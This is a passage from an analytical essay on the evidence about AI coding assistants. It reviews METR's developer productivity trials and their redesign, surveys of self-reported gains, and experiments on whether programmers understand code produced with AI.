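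The choice of tasks could also have affected the result. Bloom held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. He also held back large, open-ended ones, where he thought AI might have helped more. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks were smaller than usual and probably better defined. They can't tell which way this affected the result, because short, clear tasks suit both AI assistants and experts.

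METR could more or less rule out old models as an explanation for the slowdown, since most developers used the best ones then available. After METR excluded one developer who cheated widely, labellers found forbidden use of AI in only 3 of 54 recordings.

### How far this supports the mental-model explanation

Whiles attributed the slowdown to the assistants not having the developers' mental models of the code. Rush replied that this was an interesting account of one factor, but guessed that no single factor explained the result.

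The comparison between familiar and unfamiliar tasks is the trial's best evidence for Whiles, but it tests his idea only loosely. METR asked developers how much experience they had with the type of task. Someone who has fixed hundreds of web forms would give a high rating in any project, even one that was new to them. METR also asked whether developers could do the task from memory, which comes closer to measuring a mental model. It collected both ratings only for the second half of the tasks. Every participant also knew their project well, so the trial never compared people who had a mental model of the code with people who lacked one.

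A simpler possible explanation for the greater slowdown on familiar tasks is that experts' mental models already make them fast, so an assistant has little time to save them. Suppose that prompting an assistant and checking its work takes 40 minutes on a certain task, whoever does it. An expert who could write the code in 35 minutes loses 5 minutes by delegating, while a newcomer who would need 90 minutes saves 50. This difference arises even though the assistant's work is equally good in both cases. Whiles's argument also requires that the assistant does worse work because it doesn't know what the expert knows.

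The developers' remarks about tacit knowledge are evidence for that second claim. They are specific and plausible, but METR sometimes asked leading questions to follow up on its own hypotheses, and it did not measure how much time developers lost to missing knowledge.

A later METR experiment points to a problem other than missing private knowledge. *Research Update* (2025) describes how an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed on 18 tasks from two of the trial's projects, with no human help. The researchers read all the task descriptions and believed none required private knowledge, because the projects have good documentation and all discussion of them is public. The agent's code passed the human developers' tests 38% of the time, but none of the 15 submissions that the researchers examined by hand was ready to merge.

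Even the four that passed the tests lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor or missing documentation, and three broke the project's formatting rules. An agent could have met most of these requirements by following the projects' written rules or copying from nearby files. The same is true of Denicola's complaint about test style. A more careful agent could therefore fix many of these faults without learning any of a project's unwritten history, though Naur might answer that seeing which examples matter is part of having a theory of the program.

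In the same experiment, the researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to make the agent's work ready to merge, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. The original developers had taken an average of 78 minutes to do the tasks themselves. If those estimates are right, a developer could spend 36 minutes prompting, waiting and reading the result before delegating became slower than working by hand. Developers in the trial should then often have saved time, which makes the slowdown puzzling.

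One likely reason they did not is that the researchers had the finished human version to compare against when they made their estimates, so they could immediately see what the agent had left out. A developer in the trial had to find that out herself and read the agent's code closely enough to be sure that nothing else was wrong. METR also describes the estimates as very rough. In addition, the agent was a basic one that worked alone, whereas Cursor's users could step in at any point.

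The trial's result is consistent with the mental-model explanation but doesn't establish it, because unreliable AI output in very large projects could also have caused much of the slowdown. A better test would give the same tasks to long-standing maintainers and equally skilled newcomers, and randomly assign who may use AI. METR's follow-up, which began in August 2025, again studied people working on their own projects, so it tests newer tools but doesn't compare maintainers with newcomers.

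## Has the slowdown lasted as the tools improved?

The slowdown has probably faded, but the best attempt to measure the change produced unreliable data. METR began a second experiment in August 2025, as agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex spread among open-source developers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that the comparison was unreliable because too many people no longer wanted to work without AI.

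### The second experiment

Ten developers returned from the first trial and 47 new ones joined them. They had a median of ten years' experience and worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 codebases. As before, they listed tasks on their own projects, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The new developers came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones.

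| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, late 2025 | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both late-2025 results are consistent with no effect. AI might have saved the returning developers more than a third of their time, or it might still have slowed them down a little. *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026) warns that people have shared the −18% estimate as proof of an 18% productivity boost, which METR did not claim.

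The evidence that AI's effect changed is stronger than the evidence that it now saves time. Tasks took the returning developers 0.82 times as long with AI as without it, compared with 1.19 times for everyone in the first trial. The ratio of those two numbers is 0.69, and if we treat the trials as independent, the published intervals imply a 95% interval of about 0.50 to 0.95 for it, which excludes 1, the value for no change. But only ten of the original 16 developers returned, and AI may have slowed them down less than the others in the first trial.

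Results can also differ between trials for reasons other than better AI. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates what repeats of the first trial might find if their results varied as much as results do across trials in medicine and economics. Even with no progress in AI, a repeat could plausibly find that tasks take anything from 55% less time with AI to 193% more. The range should be narrower when the same people work on their own projects again, but this variation is still a good reason not to attribute the whole change to the tools.

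### Why METR distrusts the data

The main problem is a selection effect. More developers refused to do half their work without AI, so the trial lost some of the people who expected AI to help most. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

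Random assignment can't correct for this, because it applies only to the tasks that developers submit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Six are small bug fixes that take an hour each with or without AI. The other four are long, repetitive updates that take three hours each by hand but 45 minutes with an agent.

| Tasks she submits | Total by hand | Total with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 18 hours | 9 hours | 50% less |
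| All but two of the updates | 12 hours | 7.5 hours | 37.5% less |
| Only the bug fixes | 6 hours | 6 hours | None |

AI halves the time she needs for her work, but if she holds back all four updates, a perfectly run trial would show no effect.

METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. Some were less likely to finish a task if they weren't allowed to use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers abandoned the longest of these tasks, working without AI would look faster than it was.

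Agents also made the time logs less reliable. A developer might spend 10 minutes instructing an agent and checking its work, and fix something else during the 40 minutes it runs. She could log either 10 or 50 minutes for the agent's task. If the task would have taken her 30 minutes by hand, then AI cut the time by two thirds by the first count and increased it by two thirds by the second. Some developers also said that with AI, their finished work differed in quality or in the amount of testing and documentation. METR judged these problems less serious than the missing people and tasks.

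METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound on AI's true benefit, and that developers were likely faster with AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. The lower bound depends on developers having held back the tasks AI would have helped with most. But they chose those tasks based on how much they expected AI to help, and the first trial showed how wrong such expectations can be. Developers in that trial did have some idea of which tasks suited AI, even though they overestimated the benefit.

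An independent reanalysis of the public data from the second experiment also found that tasks took less time with AI, by 6% overall. The reduction was 12% for tasks on which developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% for the rest. The developer who gained most saved an estimated 25%. However, the analyst tried several cut-offs before choosing the one-hour cut-off, which gave a large difference between the two groups, and reported no margins of error.

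To see how much selection might matter, the analyst assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled those that had gained most. This deliberately generous assumption raised the average time saving to about 20%. The true saving could be even higher. If developers held back tasks that AI could do in a tenth of the time, the estimate would miss their effect because the trial's data contain no similar tasks.

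### What people report about their own work

Surveys don't require anyone to give up AI, but respondents have to estimate how they would have done without it. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question.

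The two answers can differ because people change what they work on when AI makes some tasks faster. In *Task Substitution and Uplift*, METR distinguishes the gain on tasks people would have done anyway, the gain on the tasks they now do, and the gain in value. Suppose a programmer at the online shop used to build ten features in a 40-hour week, at four hours each. With AI, each feature takes three hours. She uses the ten hours she saves to make ten charts of sales data, at an hour each. Without AI, each chart would have taken eight hours, so she never made any before.

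This week's work would have taken her 120 hours without AI, so she can truthfully say she did it three times as fast. But she was only 1.33 times as fast on the features, which she would have built anyway. If a chart is worth 40% as much as a feature, the week's output is worth 14 features instead of ten, or 1.4 times as much. The threefold figure is the highest because it counts every chart as eight hours of work, though she would never have spent eight hours on one.

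Respondents may also be wrong about both figures. Looking back, they estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, when the developers in the first trial were taking longer with AI than without it. This suggests that the remembered gains are too large, though it isn't a direct contradiction, because the two groups did different jobs and METR asked them about different quantities.

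Correcting the threefold speed-up for the error developers made in the first trial shrinks it, but by how much depends on the method. Those developers thought tasks took 0.80 times as long with AI, when they really took 1.19 times as long, so they underestimated the time by a third. If the survey's respondents made the same proportional error, AI would really make them about twice as fast. We could instead subtract the error in percentage points, which was 39. A threefold speed-up means 67% less time, and subtracting 39 points leaves 28% less, or 1.4 times as fast. Nobody knows whether either correction applies to different people using better tools. The perception gap is a reason to doubt the size of the reported gain, but it doesn't show that there was no gain.

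METR found some direct signs that respondents exaggerated. Seven gave at least two answers claiming that AI multiplied the value of their work by ten or more. METR could inspect public results from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. But the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. This suggests that they find it useful, although the question was hypothetical and they didn't have to give up any pay.

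Surveys inside AI companies have similar weaknesses. In May 2026, METR criticised Anthropic for using one as evidence of how much its models sped up research, citing the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions.

### Agents that finish tasks alone

By late 2026, AI companies were reporting how often agents finished work without help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, covers the company's own researchers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The success rate also depended heavily on the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

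These numbers show rapid progress, but they don't tell us how much faster a researcher works. Someone still has to describe each task and check the result, including the results that turn out to be useless. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand. Describing it to an agent takes 15 minutes, and the researcher does something else while the agent runs. If the agent fails, she throws its work away and does the task herself. Her average time is then

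describing + checking + chance of failure × 180 minutes.

The success rates in this table are OpenAI's, but the other numbers are invented.

| Agent succeeds | Checking | Average time | Compared with 180 minutes by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 30 minutes | 184 minutes | 2% more |
| 46% | 30 minutes | 142 minutes | 21% less |
| 46% | 75 minutes | 187 minutes | 4% more |

Doubling the success rate turns a small loss into a decent saving, but slow checking would cancel that saving. Real researchers could do better than this by giving agents only tasks they are likely to finish, or by repairing a failed attempt instead of starting again. They could also have agents run experiments that nobody would otherwise have time for, which would add to output without shortening any existing task.

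OpenAI's success rates describe the tasks its researchers chose to delegate, and that mix may have changed since March. The Rundown AI noted that an earlier OpenAI report left uncertain outcomes out of its success charts. In that report, people had intervened in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how fast the company's models are improving, which is further removed from a programmer's speed. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that the models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the underlying benchmark estimate as 1.9 times,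 with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and reports METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

AI would be unlikely to contribute that much if it still slowed Anthropic's engineers down. But the assessment had no control group, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from other companies, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. A doubled rate of improvement also doesn't mean each engineer works twice as fast, because progress depends on ideas, experiments and computing power as well as code.

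Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has examined a related problem with inferring researchers' speed from how much code they produce. If every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, such as deciding what to try, that work limits the gain from faster coding. An engineer who spends half her time on it can at most double her useful output, even if coding becomes instantaneous. She could produce far more than twice as much code by testing more ideas, but if most of those ideas are poor, her progress will increase much less than her code output.

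### An experiment in which everyone has AI

METR's newest experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), compares two AI models and doesn't ask anyone to work without AI. In this pilot, published on 30 November, every participant tried to make the same script for training an AI model run faster. METR randomly assigned each person Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

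METR chose the task, so participants could not hold back a difficult one. The pilot also shows how much productivity can change between two generations of model. If people using Opus 4.6 had taken 19% longer than people working by hand, a 1.8-times speed-up over Opus 4.6 would mean that Fable 5 saved about a third of the time needed by hand. But METR did not measure how long the task takes without AI, so the actual saving could be larger or smaller. The task also had an easily measured goal and was not part of the participants' own projects, so the result is weak evidence about maintainers working on code they know well.

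*We need to get serious about uplift studies* suggests another way around people's reluctance to work without AI. Researchers would estimate how long a set of tasks takes without AI, then time people doing them with the latest tools. One example is a basic JavaScript interpreter (a program that runs JavaScript code), estimated at 80 hours of unassisted work. This method would be easy to repeat for each new model. However, any error in the estimate would carry into the result, so it would help to have some people do the tasks without AI.

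### What a fading slowdown means for mental models

The mental-model explanation could be wrong. Developers may have lost time in early 2025 because agents made too many mistakes in large codebases, regardless of how much of the developers' knowledge was unwritten. Experts would then have begun to benefit like everyone else once agents made fewer mistakes.

The explanation could also have been right about weaker tools. Part of an expert's mental model is knowledge that anyone could get by reading the code, such as which files handle payments. If an agent can reliably search a million lines, the expert no longer has to supply that knowledge. The expert would still have to supply what nobody wrote down, such as why the online shop checks for an earlier payment, so the explanation would still hold, but for fewer tasks.

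Both accounts predict that the average slowdown will fade, so we can't use the average to decide between them. The test is still whether errors persist on tasks that depend on unwritten history, but METR did not report results for those tasks separately. Comparing the two groups of developers doesn't help much either. The new recruits worked on smaller, younger projects, which should have had less unwritten history, so the mental-model argument predicts that they would gain more from AI. Their estimated gain was smaller, but chance could easily explain the difference, and they too were working on code they knew.

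Evidence that AI speeds up experts would refute only the strongest version of the argument, that AI must slow down anyone who knows the code well. Even if AI speeds up both groups, experts might still gain less than newcomers on the same task, but neither METR trial tested this weaker version.

Agents seem to be improving unevenly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on a wider set of tasks than METR had used before. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models remained weaker at tasks that needed judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. Designing an evaluation differs from maintaining a program, but both involve deciding what is worth doing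 before anyone can check whether it works. If agents keep improving faster at work that a computer can check, programmers' judgement will matter more to the result, even as programmers write less of the code.

The developers in both METR trials brought years of knowledge to that judgement, most of it gained by writing code themselves. They may now direct agents well because of the mental models they built that way. If so, their faster work would be evidence that a mental model is valuable, but it would not show how someone who starts out delegating can acquire one.

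## Do programmers understand less of the code they produce with AI?

People who have just produced code with AI usually understand it less well than people who wrote more of it themselves. Three experiments published in 2026 found a significant loss, while two smaller ones found no clear difference. All five tested people soon after the work, and most participants were students. They are therefore better evidence of how a mental model first forms than of how professional teams fare over time.

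### Learning an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether programmers learn less about a new tool when AI helps them use it. The 52 participants had used Python for at least a year, and more than half had been coding for seven years or longer. None had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to use it to write a timer that ran alongside other functions, and a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Everyone had instructions and could search the web. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete solution on request.

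Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI, in which they had to find faults in code, work out what code did and apply Trio's main concepts. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Shen and Tamkin did the research. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.01). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person without AI did better than about 77% of those with it. But each group had only 26 people, so the true gap could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations.

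In exchange, the AI group finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.39). The time limit may have hidden part of the saving, because four people without AI ran out of time on the second function, while everyone with AI finished. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, AI did save a significant amount of time, but much of that saving probably came from help with basic Python syntax rather than with Trio. People without AI had struggled with the syntax, so Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints for the main experiment.

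Shen and Tamkin think people without AI learned more because they made more mistakes. The median participant ran into three errors without AI and one with it. A typical Trio mistake is forgetting to tell the program to wait for a result. Python then gives a warning, and the programmer has to work out what it means, which takes the kind of knowledge the quiz tested. The gap between the groups was largest on questions about finding faults. The explanation is plausible, but Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare types of question, and they did not vary the number of errors people met.

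Participants knew a quiz was coming, but the researchers also urged them to work fast and paid everyone the same fee. A programmer who expected to use Trio for the next year would have had more reason to study the AI's code. The quiz also measured knowledge of a library, which is only part of a mental model. Someone could know Trio well without knowing why the online shop's program checks for an earlier payment.

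### Building a game with an agent

The experiment in *(Im)Paired Programming* comes closer to measuring a mental model, because its questions were about each student's own program. In this July 2026 study, 54 computer science students had 50 minutes to build a web game, a version of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. Each player places two symbols per turn and wins by filling a whole row or column.

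The experiment randomly assigned each student one of two assistants, both running GPT-4.1. One was an agent that edited the student's files directly. The other was a chatbot that could not see the student's code and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so its users had to write the program themselves or adapt the snippets. The experiment had no group without AI, so it compared letting AI write the code with writing it with some AI help.

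Agent users finished sooner and met more of the game's requirements. Then the students answered up to 12 questions about the code they had just submitted, and could see only the snippets that the questions contained. Agent users got about 67% right, compared with about 84% for chatbot users, a significant difference (p < 0.002). The size of the gap depended on the type of question:

| Question about the student's own code | Agent users | Chatbot users | p-value |
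|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these functions and page elements does it contain? | 70% | 79% | 0.035 |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% | < 0.001 |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% | 0.004 |
| What would happen if this part changed? | 74% | 75% | 0.92 |

The largest gap was in recognising one's own code, where agent users scored only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. But people naturally remember what they typed, and a programmer can maintain a program without remembering which of two equivalent ways it uses to write a loop. The gap in knowing what a piece of code is for matters more, because a programmer who doesn't know this may delete the code or build a second version of it.

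Naur would probably have cared most about the questions on changes, since he thought a programmer's theory of a program shows in how she handles changes to it. Agent users did just as well on these questions as the other group. The researchers suggest that the questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how the program behaves. Both groups got a quarter of the answers wrong, so there was room for a difference to appear. However, each question concerned one small change with a predictable effect, such as renaming a page element so that the game could no longer update its status message, and none required choosing between two designs.

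Agent users also had more code to remember. Their game logic files averaged 125 lines, compared with 83 for chatbot users, probably because they had completed more of the game. The researchers used a language model to write each student's questions, and it might have written easier ones for simpler programs. They compared samples of questions from the two groups and found no clear difference in difficulty. The gap in understanding also remained when they adjusted for how complete each game was.

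### Extending the game without the agent

Next, the students had 20 minutes to extend their own game with a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button. Everyone now used the restricted chatbot, so nobody could have the AI write the code for them. If poor understanding makes later work harder, the students who had used the agent should have struggled.

Agent users did about as well as the others. After adjustment for prior knowledge of web programming, they met 4 percentage points more of the requirements, with a 95% interval from 16 points fewer to 24 points more.

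After the researchers adjusted for students' scores on the first version, agent users did worse than chatbot users. The researchers conclude that the agent gave people better code to start from but a worse understanding of it, and that these effects roughly cancelled out. That may be what happened, but the adjustment can't show it. The agent raised scores on the first version, so agent users and chatbot users with the same first score probably differ in ability.

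Suppose half the students in each group are strong and half are weak, and the tool doesn't affect how well anyone does on the extension. The percentages in this table are invented.

| | First version with agent | First version with chatbot | Extension, whichever tool came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong student | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Weak student | 90% | 50% | 40% |

Among students who scored 90% on the first version, the agent users are a mix of strong and weak students and average 60% on the extension, while the chatbot users are all strong and average 80%. The agent therefore appears to lower extension scores by 20 points, although it harmed nobody.

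The real data had the same pattern. Prior knowledge predicted the first score among chatbot users but not among agent users, nearly all of whom did well. The researchers included prior knowledge in their adjustment, which should reduce the problem. But they measured it with a 12-question quiz, which can't cover everything that makes someone good at building a game. The adjustment also removes a real benefit of the agent, since part of what its users gained was a more complete first version.

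A further calculation estimates that the agent added 18 points to the extension score through a better first version and took away 20 through weaker understanding. This has a similar weakness, because only the tools were assigned at random, not how well students understood their code. Students who understood it well may have extended it well because they were better programmers. The comparison without the first score is the most trustworthy, but it is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable benefit or harm. The result would have been clearer if everyone had kept working until their first version passed every test.

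### Finding planted errors

Oertel and colleagues did require working code before they tested anyone's understanding. In their experiment, published in November 2026, 35 students, academics and professional developers each received three small Java tasks: removing the last line break from a piece of text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating invoices. Each participant solved one task by hand, solved another with a chat assistant, and read only the description of the remaining one. The researchers randomly assigned the tasks to these three conditions. The assistant ran Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off.

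The participants thought the study was about code quality and efficiency, so they had no special reason to memorise anything. The researchers then planted errors in the programs, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, and asked participants to find them without running the code. Each program the participant had produced contained four errors, and the one they had never seen contained five.

| | Wrote it by hand | Produced it with AI | Had never seen it |
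|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Time spent checking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Seconds per error found, after adjustment | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |

People checked their own code 20% faster than code they had produced with AI, and found 11% more of the errors in their own code. Combining speed and errors found, they needed 22% less time per error, but this difference is only just significant (p = 0.043, 95% interval 1% to 38% less). They did better on AI-produced code than on code they had never seen, and that difference was much larger and clearer (p < 0.001), so people do build a partial mental model by writing prompts, reading the answers and fitting them together.

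Memory explained part of the difference. Participants said they had found 59% of the errors in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in the code they had produced with AI. Some also knew where to look because they had made mistakes in the same places while programming. This supports Shen and Tamkin's idea that people learn from their errors, though the evidence here is what five participants said in interviews.

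The loss was small compared with the time AI saved. Programming took an average of 14 minutes 31 seconds with AI and 24 minutes 41 seconds without it, a saving of about ten minutes. After using AI, people took 30 seconds longer to check the result and missed about one more error for every three programs. The extra missed errors would cancel the rest of the saving only if each one added about 28 minutes of work later. That could easily happen in software that charges customers' cards, but seldom in a script that someone runs once. Real code of this length would rarely contain four errors, so people would miss fewer than they did in the experiment.

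Another experiment suggests that people lose track of reasons more than facts. *How does AI-assisted coding impact code comprehension?*, an article in the newsletter Research-Driven Engineering Leadership, describes 69 people who each did one coding task with AI and one without, then answered questions about their own code. The median share of correct answers was 87.5% with AI and 100% without. AI reduced the odds of a correct answer by 42%, which means that someone who would have been right 90% of the time without AI would still be right 84% of the time with it.

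The drop was significant only for open questions, such as why someone had implemented a feature in a certain way, and not for questions about where the code did something. This fits Naur's view that a programmer with a theory of the program can justify each part of it. It also fits a simpler explanation, that people can't give the reasons for a decision because the AI made it.

### Working in an existing codebase

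These programs were small and new. The argument about mental models mainly concerns large existing programs, where a programmer has to fit a change into code that other people wrote. Two experiments tested this kind of work, and neither found that AI significantly reduced understanding.

Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) gave 15 graduate students a sports web application of 3,818 lines and asked them to add two similar features. The students had 30 minutes for each, using Copilot only for the second. With Copilot, their code passed an average of 7.2 of 13 automatic tests, up from 4.2, and they finished the first part of the task in about half the time. Both improvements were significant.

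After each feature, the students answered questions about the codebase, such as which function to inspect for a certain bug or what would happen if someone removed a block of code. They scored 7.86 out of 15 without Copilot and 7.27 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59). One student passed all 13 tests with Copilot but scored only 5 on the questions, and described the job as copying and pasting the first solution it gave.

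Everyone used Copilot second, so they already knew the application by then. That practice could account for some of the increase in tests passed. It should also have raised the scores for understanding, so the lack of any improvement could hide a loss caused by Copilot. The experiment can't separate the effects of practice and Copilot. It does show that passing more tests was no sign of understanding more, which matters to teachers and managers who judge understanding by whether code works.

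*Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* (Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of order by randomly choosing which students used AI. The 21 students had to add user registration to an online shop with 234 files for the interface and 13 for the server, using either ChatGPT running GPT-4o or ordinary web search. Then they sketched how the parts of the system fitted together and answered questions about the details. Finally, everyone added a login feature without AI or web search.

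Oertel and colleagues summarise the result as no major difference in comprehension between the two groups. One of the researchers, Storey, has warned about cognitive debt, so the team was unlikely to overlook a loss of comprehension. But the experiment was too small to be reassuring. With 21 people in two roughly equal groups, it had little more than a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Shen and Tamkin found.

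Alakmeh and colleagues argue that the averages hide large differences between people. They sorted participants into three types. Self-sufficient developers understood, planned and made the changes themselves. A second type understood the system and made their own plan, but relied on AI to carry it out. "AI-steered" developers worked quickly with AI, then struggled without it and understood little. The types usefully describe how people work, but they are weak evidence that relying on AI reduces understanding, because the researchers defined them partly by what participants understood. AI-steered developers were therefore bound to score badly on understanding.

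### Habits that went with better understanding

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings of people who had used AI and grouped these people by how they used it. Quiz scores differed much more between these groups than between people who had AI and people who didn't.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
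| Asked a question or two, then had it write the rest | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The twelve people who asked for explanations or concepts averaged about 69%, roughly the same as those who had no AI. The other twelve averaged about 33%. If how they used AI caused this difference, programmers could use it without learning less, though they would take a few minutes longer than if they delegated everything.

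People who retyped the AI's code scored about the same as those who pasted it, but took longer. This suggests that the benefit comes from thinking about the code rather than typing it.

In the experiment by Qiao and colleagues, the students who understood more kept returning to the code to check it. The eight higher scorers switched from writing code to inspecting it 10.8 times on average, compared with 2.3 times for the other seven. The higher scorers also spent less of their time reading Copilot's responses, 8% compared with 24%.

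Other experiments found similar patterns. Among the agent users in *(Im)Paired Programming*, those who approved changes file by file got 78% of the questions right, compared with 62% for those who accepted changes by sending the next prompt. Oertel and colleagues found that people took longer to spot errors if they had kept more of the AI's code or copied more of the task description into their prompts. The delay was greatest for people who did both.

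All of these are correlations, because people chose their own habits. The students who approved changes file by file had also scored 71% on a web programming quiz before they started, while those who let changes through had scored 60%, so they may have reviewed more carefully because they already understood more. Someone who is completely lost may keep asking the AI to fix the code, so the low scores of the people who did that in Shen and Tamkin's experiment don't show that asking for fixes prevents learning. The groups are also tiny, and the score of 86% comes from two people.

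The evidence for asking questions is less consistent than Shen and Tamkin's table suggests. In the game experiment, the six agent users who asked for an explanation of the codebase had the lowest average understanding of any prompting group, at 64%. The nine who wrote their requests in terms of the code, such as by naming the page element they wanted to change, had the highest, at 74%. The two groups had similar prior knowledge, but perhaps people asked for an explanation because this particular program had confused them. Requests for explanations made up only about 5% of the prompts, so the difference may mean nothing.

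To find out whether a habit helps, researchers would have to assign it at random. They could give all the programmers the same agent and require a randomly chosen half to explain each change in their own words before accepting it. None of these experiments tested reviewing an agent's plan, which would also have to be assigned at random.

Some experiments outside programming suggest that relying on an aid harms memory less when people intend to remember. Oertel and colleagues cite work by Grinschgl and others in which people who relied on an external aid did worse on a surprise memory test. The loss almost disappeared when people knew about the test beforehand, even though they still had to use the aid. Shen and Tamkin's participants also knew about their quiz, yet the AI group learned less. But the participants were working under time pressure, and programmers under pressure to finish may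 behave similarly.

### Does the loss cost time months later?

No experiment described here shows that weaker understanding slows a programmer down months later. The students who extended their game did so on the same day, and Oertel's participants looked for errors in code they had just finished. The trial by Borg and colleagues can't show whether this happens either, because the people who made the later changes were new to the code.

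The longest study of learning covers ten weeks. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports that Jošt and colleagues followed 32 undergraduates learning React, a library for building web pages. Those who relied more on AI acquired less skill, but weaker students may have relied on it more. The study also measured how well students learned a library, not how long they took to change a program they had built earlier.

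Qiao and colleagues cite a 2025 study by He and others of projects that adopted an AI coding tool. Development sped up for only the first two months, while the code remained more complex than before. Programmers might have slowed down because they understood less and less of the code, but complex code slows people down even when they understand it. Only a study that measured both understanding and complexity could separate the two explanations.

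The gap could shrink or grow with time. Much of the advantage of handwritten code in Oertel's experiment came from remembering it, and people forget their own code too. After six months, both kinds might look equally unfamiliar. But if a programmer who wrote the code by hand remembers why she rejected a simpler design, she keeps an advantage, because someone who never considered the alternatives can't learn that reason by reading the code. The existing tests mainly cover details that people forget quickly, and seldom cover the reasons for design choices.

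It is also unclear how far the results apply to professionals. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that controlled studies of learning mostly involve students and novices, while data on how people use AI at work mostly cover skilled workers and don't record what anyone learns. An experienced developer might build a good mental model from a quick review because she knows which parts of a change are likely to cause trouble, or she might only skim the change because she has many others to review that day.

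The models in these studies were old by the end of 2026. Shen and Tamkin expect more capable agents to cause a greater loss of understanding, since people would do less of the work. Oertel and colleagues note that a better model might produce code closer to what the developer expected, which would make it easier to understand. A better agent could also make the loss matter less, because a programmer at work can ask it to trace a fault or explain a function. Most of these tests took the AI away before measuring anything.

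## Does planning before the agent writes code help?

Many developers find planning worthwhile on large changes, but nobody seems to have directly tested whether programmers work faster or better when they form their own mental model before asking an agent for code. Researchers have instead studied agents that follow plans, people who review plans, and projects that keep written specifications.

### Three practices called planning

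The advice to "plan first" can mean different things. Suppose the programmer at the online shop wants an agent to build the feature that lets customers try a second card.

- She can think the problem through herself, for example by working out what a customer should see when the bank doesn't reply. This builds her mental model even if she writes nothing down.
- She can review an agent's plan in plan mode, and correct or approve it before the agent edits anything.
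- She can give the agent a written specification. In spec-driven development, the agent works from a file that describes the intended behaviour, and colleagues and later agents can read the same file.

Writing a specification and thinking a feature through often go together, but they don't have to. An agent can draft a long specification that nobody reads carefully, and a programmer who has thought hard about a feature may give the agent only two sentences. So evidence that a document helps agents doesn't show that thinking helps programmers, or the reverse.

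### One round of plan mode

In *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) asked developers to plan new features for Karakeep, an open-source bookmarking program. One task was to hide deleted bookmarks from lists and search results while letting users restore them or delete them permanently. The corrections below come from three participants.

The agent starts by exploring the program, reading files and running commands but unable to make edits. For this feature it has to find the code that deletes bookmarks, the places that display them, and the search system, which keeps its own index. It then drafts a plan that lists the files to change and the changes to make in each. A sensible draft would give each deleted bookmark a deletion date and hide every bookmark that has one.

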